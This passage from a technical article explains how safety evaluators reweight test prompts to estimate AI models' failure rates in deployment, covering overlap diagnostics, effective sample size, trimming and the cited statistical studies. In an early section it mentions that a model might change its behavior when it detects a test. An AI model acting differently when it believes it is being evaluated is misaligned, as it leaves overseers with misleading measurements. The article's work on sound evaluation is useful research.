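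The detector labeled 94.62% of production trajectories as production, but at most 1.1% of evaluation trajectories. If the evaluation trajectories labeled as production covered all the production traffic with that label, their average importance weight would have to be at least 86. In a test of 1,000 trajectories, about 11 would have to represent nearly 95% of traffic. Alternatively, much of this traffic may have no counterpart in the evaluations. The detection rates are consistent with either case.

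The 6.5% limit was calculated for trajectories, because the detector received the model's responses and tool results as well as the prompts, but importance weighting uses only inputs. If the model and its environment respond to a given input in the same way in both settings, any difference between the trajectories must come from the inputs. The total variation distance is then the same for both, and the limit applies to inputs too. If they respond differently, for example because the model changes its behavior when it detects a test, the inputs could overlap more than the trajectories do. The format cues named in the detector's output are mostly found in prompts, which suggests that the inputs account for much of the difference.

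The 6.5% limit applies only to the evaluations and the part of OpenAI's traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, not to safety tests in general. None of the six kinds of evaluation was a set of red-team prompts like AdvBench, and a harmful request written in the style of an ordinary user might be much harder to recognize as a test than a mathematics exam. The traffic came from ChatGPT conversations and left out OpenAI's coding product, Codex, and its API. Requests to edit code are more common there, so that traffic might look more like a coding test.

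### Why classifier scores can mislead

An evaluator with a sample of traffic can check overlap for a particular test, usually starting with the classifier score e(x), the estimated probability that an input came from the test. The evaluator plots the scores of test prompts and deployment prompts side by side and looks for score ranges where only one group appears. In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call this the "eyeball test" and warn that it has no known error rate.

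The most extreme scores matter most, but finite samples make them unreliable. A sample of traffic will miss the rarest kinds of input, so the plot cannot show whether the test lacks them. The classifier's scores can also hide a mismatch that is present in the sample. Lei and colleagues simulated 500 observations with 1,000 covariates and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, a common precaution when covariates outnumber observations. The penalty pulls scores toward the middle, so overlap looked much better than it was.

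The error can also make overlap look worse than it is. In a second simulation, with 1,000 observations and 50 covariates, group membership was assigned by coin toss, so every true score was 0.5. An ordinary logistic regression fit chance patterns in the data and produced scores far from 0.5, which made perfect overlap look poor. In both simulations, the researchers had chosen the right form of model.

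A standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution does not solve the problem, because with enough data it can detect a difference even when reweighting would work very well. For example, if every true score is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the pools are of equal size, no weight exceeds 1.5.

### O-values

Lei and colleagues instead calculate an upper confidence limit on overlap, which they call an O-value. It applies to the largest η for which strict overlap holds, meaning that every score is between η and 1 − η. An O-value of 0.02 at 95% confidence means that the true η is probably no higher than 0.02. The method has four steps:

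1. Split the combined sample of test and deployment prompts at random into two halves.
2. Train a classifier on the first half and use it to score the second.
3. Measure how far apart the two groups' scores are in the second half, and reduce that figure to allow for sampling error.
4. Calculate the largest η that is compatible with a difference of that size.

An upper limit on overlap based on the classifier's scores holds for the original inputs, however bad the classifier is. Grouping inputs by score averages the true e(x) within each group, and an average cannot be more extreme than the most extreme value in it. The scores can therefore make overlap look better than it is, but not worse. A weak classifier gives a high limit, which is not very informative.

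The four types of O-value measure the difference between the groups in different ways: by average scores, by ranks, by classification errors, or by the tails of the score distributions. The tails are especially useful for reweighting toward deployment, which requires only that e(x) not be too low. With equal pools, the limit for this one-sided condition is

$$\eta \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\nu}$$

where ν is the largest ratio of traffic share to test share in either tail, for any cutoff. Suppose that the second half has 1,000 prompts from each pool, and that 900 deployment prompts but only 10 test prompts score below a cutoff chosen in advance. The observed ratio is 90. Allowing for sampling error, the traffic share could be as low as 88.0% and the test share as high as 1.83%, which gives a ratio of 48 and an O-value of about 0.02. The evaluator can be 95% confident that some importance weights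 must be at least 48. Lei and colleagues also allow for choosing the cutoff after seeing the scores, which requires a larger margin for error.

The method was applied to 185 participants in an American job-training program. When they were compared with 260 people from the same randomized trial, the tail-based O-value was 0.48, which gave no sign of a problem. When they were compared with 15,992 people from a national survey, it was 0.0026. Part of that drop comes from the group sizes, because with so few participants even random assignment could not give an η above 0.0114. The O-value was less than a quarter of this maximum, so overlap was still poor. Evaluators face the same problem when they compare a small test with a large traffic sample. They can either judge the O-value against the maximum for their sample sizes or use samples of equal size.

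A low O-value is strong evidence that overlap is poor, but a high one is not evidence that it is good. No method can guarantee good overlap without further assumptions, because real traffic may always include some kind of input that the test lacks and that is too rare to appear in a finite sample. Under the strict definition, even one such kind reduces η to zero, however rare it is. Lei and colleagues therefore also give a version that ignores a chosen fraction of the most extreme scores.

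The method assumes that observations are independent, which benchmark prompts often are not. Kaur notes that many come from a modest number of templates and their paraphrases. If paraphrases of one prompt end up in both halves of the data, the classifier can recognize them, and the test prompts will look easier to distinguish from traffic than new prompts of the same type would be. Keeping each family of prompts in a single half would reduce this problem.

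### Describing the gap in words

An evaluator can learn from an O-value that overlap is poor, but not which inputs are missing. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) introduces OverRule, a method that describes the region of overlap in short logical rules. OverRule first finds the region that contains data by learning rules that separate real observations from random background points. Within that region, it trains a classifier and marks the points where both groups are reasonably likely. It then learns a short set of rules that reproduces those marks.

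The first step is necessary because a classifier gives a score to any input. If neither the test nor the traffic sample contains a legal contract in Swahili, the classifier's score for one is only a guess, but it may still be 0.5, which looks like perfect overlap.

The rules give up some accuracy to be readable. On a version of the job-training data, Oberst and colleagues found that a logistic regression identified the region of overlap with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for rules that used 21 conditions. They also studied which surgical patients could plausibly receive a high or a low dose of opioids. The rules covered 27% of patients, selecting them mostly by type of surgery. Two surgeons and a medical student found these rules easy to interpret, but had more trouble with the rules for patients outside the overlap, which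 were full of double negatives.

A safety evaluator most needs to know which inputs fall outside the overlap. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, give a method for describing them. They divide the classifier scores into 100 bins and look for bins that contain only one of the two groups. After checking that each gap is too large to be chance, they train a decision tree to find what the observations in the gaps have in common, and turn its branches into sentences. In a trial on a software company's email data, they deleted one segment of customers, defined by the age of their profiles and the time since their last email. The method found the gap and recovered the rule that defined the segment.

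Such a tree, applied to deployment prompts, might show that the test lacks conversations with more than 12 turns and at least one tool call, which an evaluator could then add. Wolf and colleagues aim to detect structural gaps, but their statistical check shows only that one group is much rarer than the other in a given bin, not that it could never appear there. To know whether a gap is structural, the evaluator has to look at how the test was built.

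Decision trees can also identify where test prompts and real traffic overlap, without a separate set of scores. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) describes one earlier method that fits a tree to predict group membership directly. The paper's own method, BICauseTree, chooses splits to make the two groups comparable within each branch, and gives no estimate for branches without overlap. A safety report could likewise give failure rates for the kinds of input that the test covers and leave the others blank.

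These rules depend on features that people can understand. A rule about the 212th number in an embedding would not be useful, and Oberst and colleagues leave open how well their method scales to many dimensions. The evaluator therefore has to describe prompts by properties such as language, topic, length and tool use, and the check will miss any difference those properties leave out. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts could match ordinary harassment-related messages on all four, and the rules would then show good overlap despite the way OpenAI selected those prompts.

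## What weak overlap does to a reweighted estimate

When a test and real traffic barely overlap, the few test prompts that resemble traffic get very large weights, and the reweighted rate depends almost entirely on them. A test of 1,000 prompts can then give about as much information as a test of 25. This happens even if every kind of traffic appears somewhere in the test.

### Effective sample size

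Effective sample size, the equivalent number of equally weighted prompts, measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of prompt i. If all n prompts have the same weight, the formula gives n. If one prompt has all the weight, it gives 1. For the three tested kinds in the four-kind example, the sums are as follows.

| Kind of input | Test prompts | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
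|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 800 | 0.00625 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 180 | 0.028 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Borderline questions | 20 | 4.5 | 90 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 100 | 405.17 |

The effective sample size is 100²/405.17, or about 25. The 20 borderline questions carry 90% of the weight, and the other 980 prompts account for only about five of the 25.

The one failed borderline question supplies 89% of the 0.505% estimate. The estimate would have been 0.055% if the model had passed that question, and 0.955% if it had failed one more borderline question. In the covered tenth of traffic, the estimated rate is 5.05%, and 25 equally weighted responses would give that rate a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points.

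A larger test helps only if the new prompts are of the right kind. Adding 80 borderline questions would raise the effective sample size from about 25 to about 123, while adding 10,000 plain harmful requests would leave it at about 25.

The same arithmetic applies to the detection rates that Williams and colleagues published. For the reweighted evaluations to match production, the 1.1% of them, at most, that the detector took for production would have to carry 94.62% of the total weight. The effective sample size is largest when the weights are equal within each of the detector's two groups, which gives

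$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.9462^2}{0.011}+\dfrac{0.0538^2}{0.989}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{81} \;\approx\; 1.2\%$$

A thousand evaluation trajectories would have an effective sample size of at most 12. This limit assumes that the evaluations cover all production traffic. If they don't, no set of weights can reproduce the production mix, and the effective sample size describes only the part they cover.

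### How many samples importance sampling needs

Importance sampling is the general name for estimating an average over one distribution from weighted samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved how many samples it takes. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the importance weight over deployment inputs:

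$$L = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

About e<sup>L</sup> samples are necessary and sufficient. This threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale, and the margin around it depends on how much the log-weight varies across deployment inputs. With far fewer samples, even the average weight will probably be well below its expected value of 1, because the sample is missing the inputs with the largest weights. L is infinite if the test entirely lacks some kind of deployment traffic.

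When inputs differ in many independent ways, each difference adds to L and therefore multiplies the number of samples needed. For the earlier example of an embedding with 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates, e<sup>L</sup> is about 47 if test and traffic differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each coordinate, about 4.7 million if they differ by 0.2, and about 10<sup>15</sup> if they differ by 0.3. These figures are rough, but the last is impractical under any plausible margin of error.

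Effective sample size corresponds to a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence. In large samples, one plus this divergence equals the nominal sample size divided by the effective one. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of that ratio, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e<sup>L</sup> never exceeds it and can be far below it. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. By their formulas, e<sup>L</sup> is about 3,700, but a calculation based on variance gives a required sample size of about 2.8 million. The variance includes enormous weights that are too rare to affect the estimate much, so a low effective sample size can make the estimate look less reliable than it is.

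Safety failures are also harder to estimate because they are rare. An estimate that is off by 0.1 percentage points is useless if the true rate is 0.01%. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for this case, where the error must be small relative to the true rate. The number of samples needed then depends on the divergence between the test and the deployment interactions in which the model fails. A test needs fewer samples than random traffic would if it is rich in the failures that users encounter, but it can need more if it is rich in other failures.

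The four-kind example is of the second sort. Suppose its measured failure rates are correct and the model never fails on ordinary tasks. About 89% of deployment failures then involve borderline questions, but 1,000 test prompts produce only one such failure on average. The theorem's threshold is about 500 test prompts, give or take a factor of five, compared with about 200 for a random sample of deployment traffic. The test is therefore less efficient than random traffic, even though its raw failure rate is more than five times as high.

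### Why small samples usually underestimate

*Beyond exponential tilting* applies the theorem to rare events and shows that, below the threshold, the estimate is very likely to be much lower than the true probability, because the sample probably lacks the items that carry most of the weight. The estimate is still right on average, since occasional large overestimates make up for frequent underestimates, but an evaluator usually runs the test only once and so will probably get an underestimate.

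If the model truly fails on 5% of borderline questions, a set of 20 will contain no failures 36% of the time. The estimate would then come only from the other two kinds, and would typically be about 0.055%, a ninth of the covered traffic's true contribution. The usual standard error, calculated from the same data, would be only 0.012 percentage points. The evaluator would therefore report a failure rate that is too low, with a confidence interval too narrow to include the true value.

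Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this weakness is general. For any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, however different the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof is impractically large (about 10<sup>303</sup> for a tolerance of 0.1), but their coin example shows the same problem at realistic sizes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as they drew up to a million samples, although the actual error showed that the estimate had not converged.

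They suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if that average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the four-kind example, each borderline question has 4.5% of the total weight, so the estimate would fail this test.

### A measured collapse with guaranteed overlap

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures such a collapse in language models, although it reweights responses, not prompts. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring program picks the best one. The paper estimates how often the picked response would be correct, using a log with only one graded response per prompt. A logged response gets a large weight if it would probably have beaten N − 1 others, and a weight near zero if it would probably have lost.

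In a test of the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nothing changes at N = 1, and all 3,973 prompts count fully. When N is 256, the log gives only as much information as about 25 equally weighted prompts. When N is 512, that number drops to about 10, and just one prompt in 200 has any weight.

Overlap holds in the strict sense here, because the model can write every response that best-of-N can pick and no weight can exceed N. In practice, the estimates are still poor. At N = 256, across six combinations of model and scoring program, the 95% confidence intervals from plain weighting contained the true accuracy in 92% to 95% of runs but were 63 to 74 percentage points wide. A doubly robust estimator gave intervals 13 to 36 points wide, but these contained the true accuracy in only 75% to 90% of runs.

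Reweighted estimates can lead to bad decisions when overlap is weak. Schweisthal and colleagues found that for one combination, where the best choice was N = 1, choosing the N with the highest doubly robust estimate lowered accuracy in 73% of runs.

### Why a healthy effective sample size can mislead

A low effective sample size is a warning that a reweighted estimate may be unreliable, but a high one is weak evidence that the estimate is sound. The formula uses only the weights of sampled inputs, so it doesn't account for traffic that the sample lacks.

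Suppose the evaluator in the four-kind example rebuilds the test with 50 plain harmful requests, 50 disguised ones and 900 borderline questions. The three kinds occur in these proportions in covered traffic, so every prompt now has a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size rises from 25 to 1,000, the maximum possible. The test still has no ordinary tasks, so it still covers only 10% of traffic. The only sign of this gap in the weights is their low average, which no longer shows once the estimate is divided by the sum of the weights.

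Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a more extreme case, in which their own diagnostic also fails. Suppose a million inputs are equally common in the test distribution. Half of deployment traffic consists of one of them, and the other half is spread evenly over the whole million. A test of 1,000 random inputs will miss the popular one 99.9% of the time. When it does, every input in the test has a weight of 0.5, so no weight dominates and the effective sample size is 1,000. The overlap condition holds because the test distribution includes every input, but the sample is much too small.

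Evaluators can also raise the effective sample size by capping or dropping the largest weights. This makes the weights more even but adds no information about the traffic that the heavily weighted prompts represented.

Another way to handle weak overlap is to match inputs by meaning. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, simulated a language model evaluation with 1,000 human-rated responses from an old model and 2,000 unrated ones from a new model. When the two distributions were far apart, almost all the importance weights were close to zero, so the weighted correction in a doubly robust estimate became negligible, leaving the predictions essentially uncorrected. *OTROPE* therefore replaces these weights with ones that bring the rated sample as close as possible to the unrated one in an embedding. This method had the lowest error in the simulation at every size of shift.

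In its basic form, this matching gives each new item's weight to the nearest rated item, however far away that is. Applied to prompts, it would give the weight of ordinary tasks to whichever test prompts were closest, perhaps the borderline questions. The weights would add up correctly, and a reader couldn't tell from them that ordinary tasks were missing from the test.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

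*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives the clearest experimental case of poor estimates despite a high effective sample size. Landesberg and Narayan wanted to compare language model configurations, which they call policies, using responses from only one configuration. They expected that making the weights more even would allow this, but found that it didn't.

They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt:

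- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, which supplied the logged responses
- the same model and system prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a policy that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality answers

GPT-5 scored every response for quality, and Landesberg and Narayan treated its scores as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, which was about 16 times cheaper, served as an everyday judge.

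The weighting method used only the logged responses. To estimate another policy's quality, it weighted each response by its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. These raw weights were extremely uneven. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed them by making them rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, then combined the rising, falling and equal weights in the mix that gave the lowest variance.

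| Policy evaluated | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Share of logged responses typical of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the nominal size to over 80%. But the smoothed estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Estimates from the raw weights ranked them correctly 38% of the time.

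The alternative was to have each policy write fresh responses, which the cheap judge scored. A small sample of GPT-5 scores was used to convert the judge's scores into GPT-5's, with an adjustment for response length. This method needs no importance weights. It ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average over the same range of sample sizes and numbers of GPT-5 scores. A doubly robust combination of fresh and logged responses also reached 94%, so adding the logged responses did not improve the ordering.

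### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Choose any region T of prompts and responses. Let α be the share of the target policy's output that falls in T, and β the share of the logged output that does. Then for n logged responses,

$$\text{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2_T}$$

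Here σ<sub>T</sub> is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any single prompt and response in T, and χ²<sub>T</sub> measures how differently the two policies spread their output within T. The middle factor grows as coverage gets worse. If 90% of the target's output falls in a region that contains 1% of the logged output, the standard error is at least nine times σ<sub>T</sub>/√n.

The proof uses only the noise from responses inside T. Those responses make up a fraction β of the log but must receive a fraction α of the total weight, so their squared weights contribute at least α²/β to the variance. With the detection rates from Williams and colleagues, α²/β is 81, the same number that limited the effective sample size.

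The coverage diagnostic in the table's last column estimates β. Landesberg and Narayan score each response by its average negative log-probability per token under the target policy (a token is a word or part of one), so more likely responses score lower. They set the cutoff for T so that it contains the lowest-scoring 90% of the target policy's own responses, which fixes α at 0.9. They then calculate the share of logged responses that fall in T, and advise against relying on the logged data if that share is below 0.70. Only the copy with a different seed reached 0.70.

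The experiment supports this warning but does not isolate poor coverage as the cause. With α at 0.9 and β between 0.19 and 0.49, the factor α/√β is only 1.3 to 2.1. The study reports overall factors of 24 to 61 for the same three policies, so most of the loss must come from the mismatch within T. The probabilities behind the weights were also unreliable. The copy with a different seed should have had an effective sample size of 100% before smoothing, but it had 26%. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they cannot separate this problem from poor coverage.

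The bound also applies to the true weights, while the 47% came from smoothed weights. Smoothing can push the standard error below the bound, but only by using weights that no longer reproduce the target's mix of responses. As the smoothed weights become nearly equal, each policy's estimate gets close to the average score of the logged responses, and the ranking becomes arbitrary. This may also explain why the smoothed estimates had small errors, about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they ranked the policies so badly. That error excludes the unhelpful policy, and the remaining policies had similar scores.

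A simulation in the same study gives cleaner evidence because its weights were exact. When the policies differed by a medium or large amount, the share of logged responses typical of the target policy fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400 tokens. The error of the weighted estimates grew by a factor of 20 to 50, while the error from fresh responses stayed near 0.01 at every length. Small differences at each token accumulate over a long response, just as small gaps accumulate over the coordinates of an embedding.

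### From responses to prompts

Causal Judge Evaluation and the best-of-N study both reweight responses to a fixed set of prompts. Every policy in the experiment answered the same prompts, so the experiment did not have to correct for a difference between test prompts and user messages. The 94% accuracy of fresh responses is therefore not evidence that fresh responses to red-team prompts would predict a deployment rate.

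The coverage bound carries over because its proof works for any two distributions. Let T be the borderline questions in the four-kind example, with α = 0.09, β = 0.02 and n = 1,000. Each response is a pass or a fail, so at a failure rate of 5% its standard deviation is 0.22. The standard error is then at least 0.44 percentage points, for an estimate of 0.505%. The bound is informative only if the model sometimes fails and sometimes passes on every input in T, because a single input on which it never fails makes σ<sub>T</sub> zero.

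The effect of length partly carries over to model evaluations. A model's input includes the earlier conversation, so a long conversation in deployment is unlikely to have a close match in a test. How much this matters depends on how much detail the evaluator uses to describe inputs.

The 0.70 threshold doesn't carry over to safety evaluations. Landesberg and Narayan set it for about 5,000 prompts and quality differences of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most failure rates of interest are far smaller than 0.02. Their definition of T doesn't carry over directly either, because it requires the probability of each item under the target distribution. A language model can supply this probability for a response, but nobody has an equivalent for the messages users will send.

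An evaluator with a sample of traffic can instead define T by observable features. For example, T might be the range of topics, lengths and numbers of turns that includes 90% of user conversations, and β the share of test prompts in that range. In the four-kind example, ordinary tasks make up 90% of traffic and none of the test, so α is 0.9 and β is zero. If the model sometimes fails on these tasks, the bound is infinite, and adding more prompts of the other three kinds doesn't change that.

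## Trimming and overlap weights: estimating for part of the traffic

When a test represents only some kinds of traffic well, an evaluator can estimate the failure rate for those kinds alone. Trimming does this by dropping inputs whose weights are extreme or undefined. Overlap weights do it gradually, by counting an input less if it is rare in either the test or deployment. Both methods give more precise estimates, but only because they change the population that the estimate describes. In the four-kind example, they produce failure rates of about 5%, all of which exclude the ordinary tasks that make up 90% of traffic.

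### Dropping inputs and capping weights

Unlike trimming, capping (also called truncation) keeps every input and replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this distinction extremely important in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*. A trimmed estimate can be unbiased for the smaller population it describes, whereas capping keeps the whole population as the target but biases the estimate, because the capped inputs count for less than they should.

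In the four-kind example, each borderline question has a weight of 4.5, so in a test of 1,000 prompts it represents 0.45% of traffic. Capping the weight at 1 reduces this to 0.1%. The 20 borderline questions then represent 2% of traffic instead of 9%, and the estimated contribution of the three tested kinds falls from 0.505 percentage points to 0.155.

Analysts often set the limit by percentile. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, give the example of capping weights at their 5th and 95th percentiles, and they criticize such thresholds as arbitrary and open to cherry-picking. Here, borderline questions are only 2% of the test prompts, so the 95th percentile of the weights is 0.028, the weight of a disguised harmful request. The cap cuts the weight of a borderline question from 4.5 to 0.028. The effective sample size rises from 25 to about 600, but borderline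 questions now have only 5% of the total weight, although they make up 90% of covered traffic. The estimated contribution falls to 0.058 points, about a ninth of the correct figure.

Some statisticians have designed caps and cutoffs that loosen as the sample grows, so that the bias eventually disappears. Liu and colleagues note that these methods work only for practical gaps in overlap. If the test can never include ordinary tasks, loosening the cap cannot restore them.

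### The 0.1 to 0.9 rule

Most trimming rules use the classifier score e(x). Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out which scores to drop when comparing treated and untreated people, where e(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x received the treatment. If outcomes are equally noisy in both groups, the variance of the estimated effect at x is proportional to

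$$\frac{1}{e(x)}+\frac{1}{1-e(x)}=\frac{1}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}$$

This quantity is large when the score is near 0 or 1, because one of the groups then has almost nobody like that person. Dropping such people shrinks the sample but also removes the noisiest comparisons. Crump and colleagues proved that the best compromise is to drop anyone for whom the quantity is more than twice its average among the people who remain. This rule keeps only people with scores between α and 1 − α for some cutoff α.

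The best cutoff depends on how the scores are distributed, but across the distributions that Crump and colleagues simulated, a fixed cutoff of 0.1 never gave a variance more than 4% above the minimum. The journal version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), therefore offers the rule of thumb of discarding everyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9.

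The rule can remove most of a dataset. Crump and colleagues applied their method to the job-training program that Lei and colleagues also studied, with a different national survey as the comparison group. The best cutoff for those data was 0.066, which left 312 of 2,675 people. Crump and colleagues changed the population because the data could not support a precise estimate for the original one. They did not argue that the 312 people were of special interest, and they recommended reporting the imprecise estimate for everybody alongside the precise one for the people who remain.

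For a safety test, e(x) is the probability that an input came from the test. With equal pools, the four kinds of input have these scores:

| Kind of input | Score e(x) | Importance weight | 0.1 to 0.9 rule | One-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.994 | 0.00625 | Drop | Keep |
| Disguised harmful requests | 0.973 | 0.028 | Drop | Keep |
| Borderline questions | 0.182 | 4.5 | Keep | Keep |
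| Ordinary tasks | 0 | Undefined | Drop | Drop |
| *Test prompts kept* | | | 20 | 1,000 |
| *Traffic described* | | | 9% | 10% |
| *Estimated failure rate* | | | 5% | 5.05% |

The rule of thumb keeps only the 20 borderline questions, which represent 9% of traffic. It discards 980 prompts and 26 of the 27 failures.

### Why a one-sided rule suits deployment better

That rule is too strict here because Crump and colleagues made it for comparing two treatments, which requires outcomes from both groups. Predicting a deployment rate requires outcomes only from the test, so only scores near zero cause problems. Plain harmful requests, with scores near 1, are the easiest to handle because there are 800 of them to measure the failure rate, and their weight is so small that an error in that rate would hardly affect the prediction.

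Medical researchers meet the same asymmetry when they want a treatment's effect only on the people who received it. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017) explains that treated people with scores near 1 have no similar untreated people to show what would have happened without the treatment. The best rule for this problem trims at that end only, as Crump and colleagues also proved. Deployment inputs correspond to the treated people here, since they are the ones the estimate should describe. In terms of the probability that an input came from the test, the rule becomes

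$$\text{keep } x \text{ if } e(x) \ge \alpha$$

Any cutoff above zero and up to 0.18 keeps all three tested kinds of traffic, which make up 10% of the total. The estimated failure rate is 5.05% and the effective sample size is 25, the same as when an evaluator divides by the sum of the weights. But with a cutoff, the evaluator chooses which traffic to leave out and can report that choice.

A higher cutoff would make the estimate more precise but less useful. If the evaluator also dropped borderline questions, the effective sample size would rise from 25 to 588, and the standard error would fall from 4.4 percentage points to 1.1. But the estimated rate of 5.5% would describe only harmful requests, which are 1% of traffic. A trimmed rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports what share of traffic it describes and which kinds of input it leaves out.

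The cutoff also depends on the sizes of the two pools. Suppose the evaluator trains the classifier on the 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 user messages, without correcting for the imbalance. The test has 20 borderline questions and the traffic sample now has 9,000, so their score falls to 0.002. The scores of plain and disguised harmful requests fall to 0.62 and 0.26. The 0.1 to 0.9 rule would then keep the harmful requests and drop the borderline questions, the reverse of what happens with equal pools. Setting the cutoff on the importance weight, at 9 for example, avoids this problem because the weight already accounts for the pool sizes.

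Even with a sensible scale, the choice of cutoff can change the answer substantially. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, compared yearly health spending by white and Hispanic adults in an American survey, after weighting the two groups to have similar characteristics. The difference was $512 with everyone included, $446 after they discarded people with scores outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99, $1,247 with a cutoff of 0.05, and $1,166 with a cutoff of 0.1. Capping gave a similar spread. The trimmed figures could all be correct, since each describes a different set of people. But an analyst who tries several cutoffs can choose the most convenient result, and a developer reporting a failure rate could do the same. Choosing the cutoff before grading any responses would prevent this.

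### How far a trimmed rate can be from the deployment rate

The trimmed rate of 5.05% would be about right as an estimate of the deployment rate if the model failed on ordinary tasks as often as on the tested kinds. It would be about ten times too high if the model failed on one ordinary task in 10,000. Without an assumption about the dropped traffic, the model's failure rate on it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

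In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) bound this bias by assuming that similar people have similar outcomes. They split a treatment effect into the contributions from people with good overlap and from everyone else. They calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the first part. For the second, they take the worst case over every pattern of outcomes in which two people's expected outcomes differ by no more than L times the distance between their characteristics. They add the two intervals to get one for the whole population, which has 95% confidence if each of the two has 97.5% confidence.

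Nobody knows the right value of L, so Ma and colleagues vary it. They increase L until the study's main finding no longer holds, then ask whether outcomes could plausibly change that fast. To help judge this, they measure how fast the predicted outcomes change where overlap is good.

They tested the method on 539 people from a randomized experiment with bonuses for unemployed people who found work, so they knew the effect for the whole group. They then simulated datasets in which the people with the most extreme predicted effects had almost no counterparts, and trimmed each dataset at whichever cutoff gave the shortest confidence interval, as an analyst might. As overlap got worse, the trimmed intervals missed the true effect more often. The worst-case interval for the people with poor overlap contained their true effect when they took L from the data with good overlap, though it was wider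 than the trimmed interval.

The same approach could work for prompts if the evaluator had a meaningful way to measure the distance between them. Suppose ordinary tasks are 0.5 units from the nearest borderline questions in some embedding, and ignore sampling error. If the failure rate can change by at most 4 percentage points per unit, the model fails on 3% to 7% of ordinary tasks, and the deployment failure rate is between 3.2% and 6.8%. If the failure rate can change by up to 20 points per unit, the deployment failure rate is between 0.5% and 14.0%.

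For language models, the smoothness assumption is hard to defend. A plain harmful request and the same request hidden in a story may be close together in an embedding, yet in the example the model fails ten times as often on the disguised version. Measuring L among harmful and borderline prompts also gives little information about how fast the failure rate changes between those prompts and requests about spreadsheets and letters. The method is still useful for stating the assumption, because a developer who wants to present the trimmed rate as the deployment rate would have to say how similar the model's behavior must be on the dropped traffic.

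*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* takes a simpler approach that needs no distance. It divides the target population into three groups. The unrepresented group is people the trial's rules excluded, the underrepresented group is people who were eligible but very unlikely to take part, and the well-represented group is everyone else. A weighted estimate covers only the well-represented group. For each of the other two, the researcher assumes that the effect is k times the effect in the well-represented group and tries a range of values for k.

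The paper applied this to a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine, with a target population of 166,270 American patients. The trial had excluded minors and pregnant women, who made up 2% of that population. Another 8% were underrepresented, including many Black patients aged 55 to 64 who did not inject drugs. For the remaining 90%, methadone raised the share of patients who completed treatment by 24.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.3 to 31.1). Even if k were −4, meaning that methadone harmed the other two groups four times as much as it helped the 90%, the average effect over all patients would still be about 12 points in methadone's favor.

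The conclusion was so robust because the trial represented nine patients in ten. The four-kind example has these proportions reversed. If the model's failure rate on ordinary tasks is k times the 5.05% rate on covered traffic, then

$$\text{deployment rate} = (0.1+0.9k)\times 5.05\%$$

A failure rate can't be negative, so k starts at zero. As k goes from 0 to 4, the deployment failure rate rises from 0.5% to 18.7%. Trimming followed by this kind of sensitivity analysis works when the dropped part of the traffic is small, but for most safety tests it is likely to be large.

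### Overlap weights

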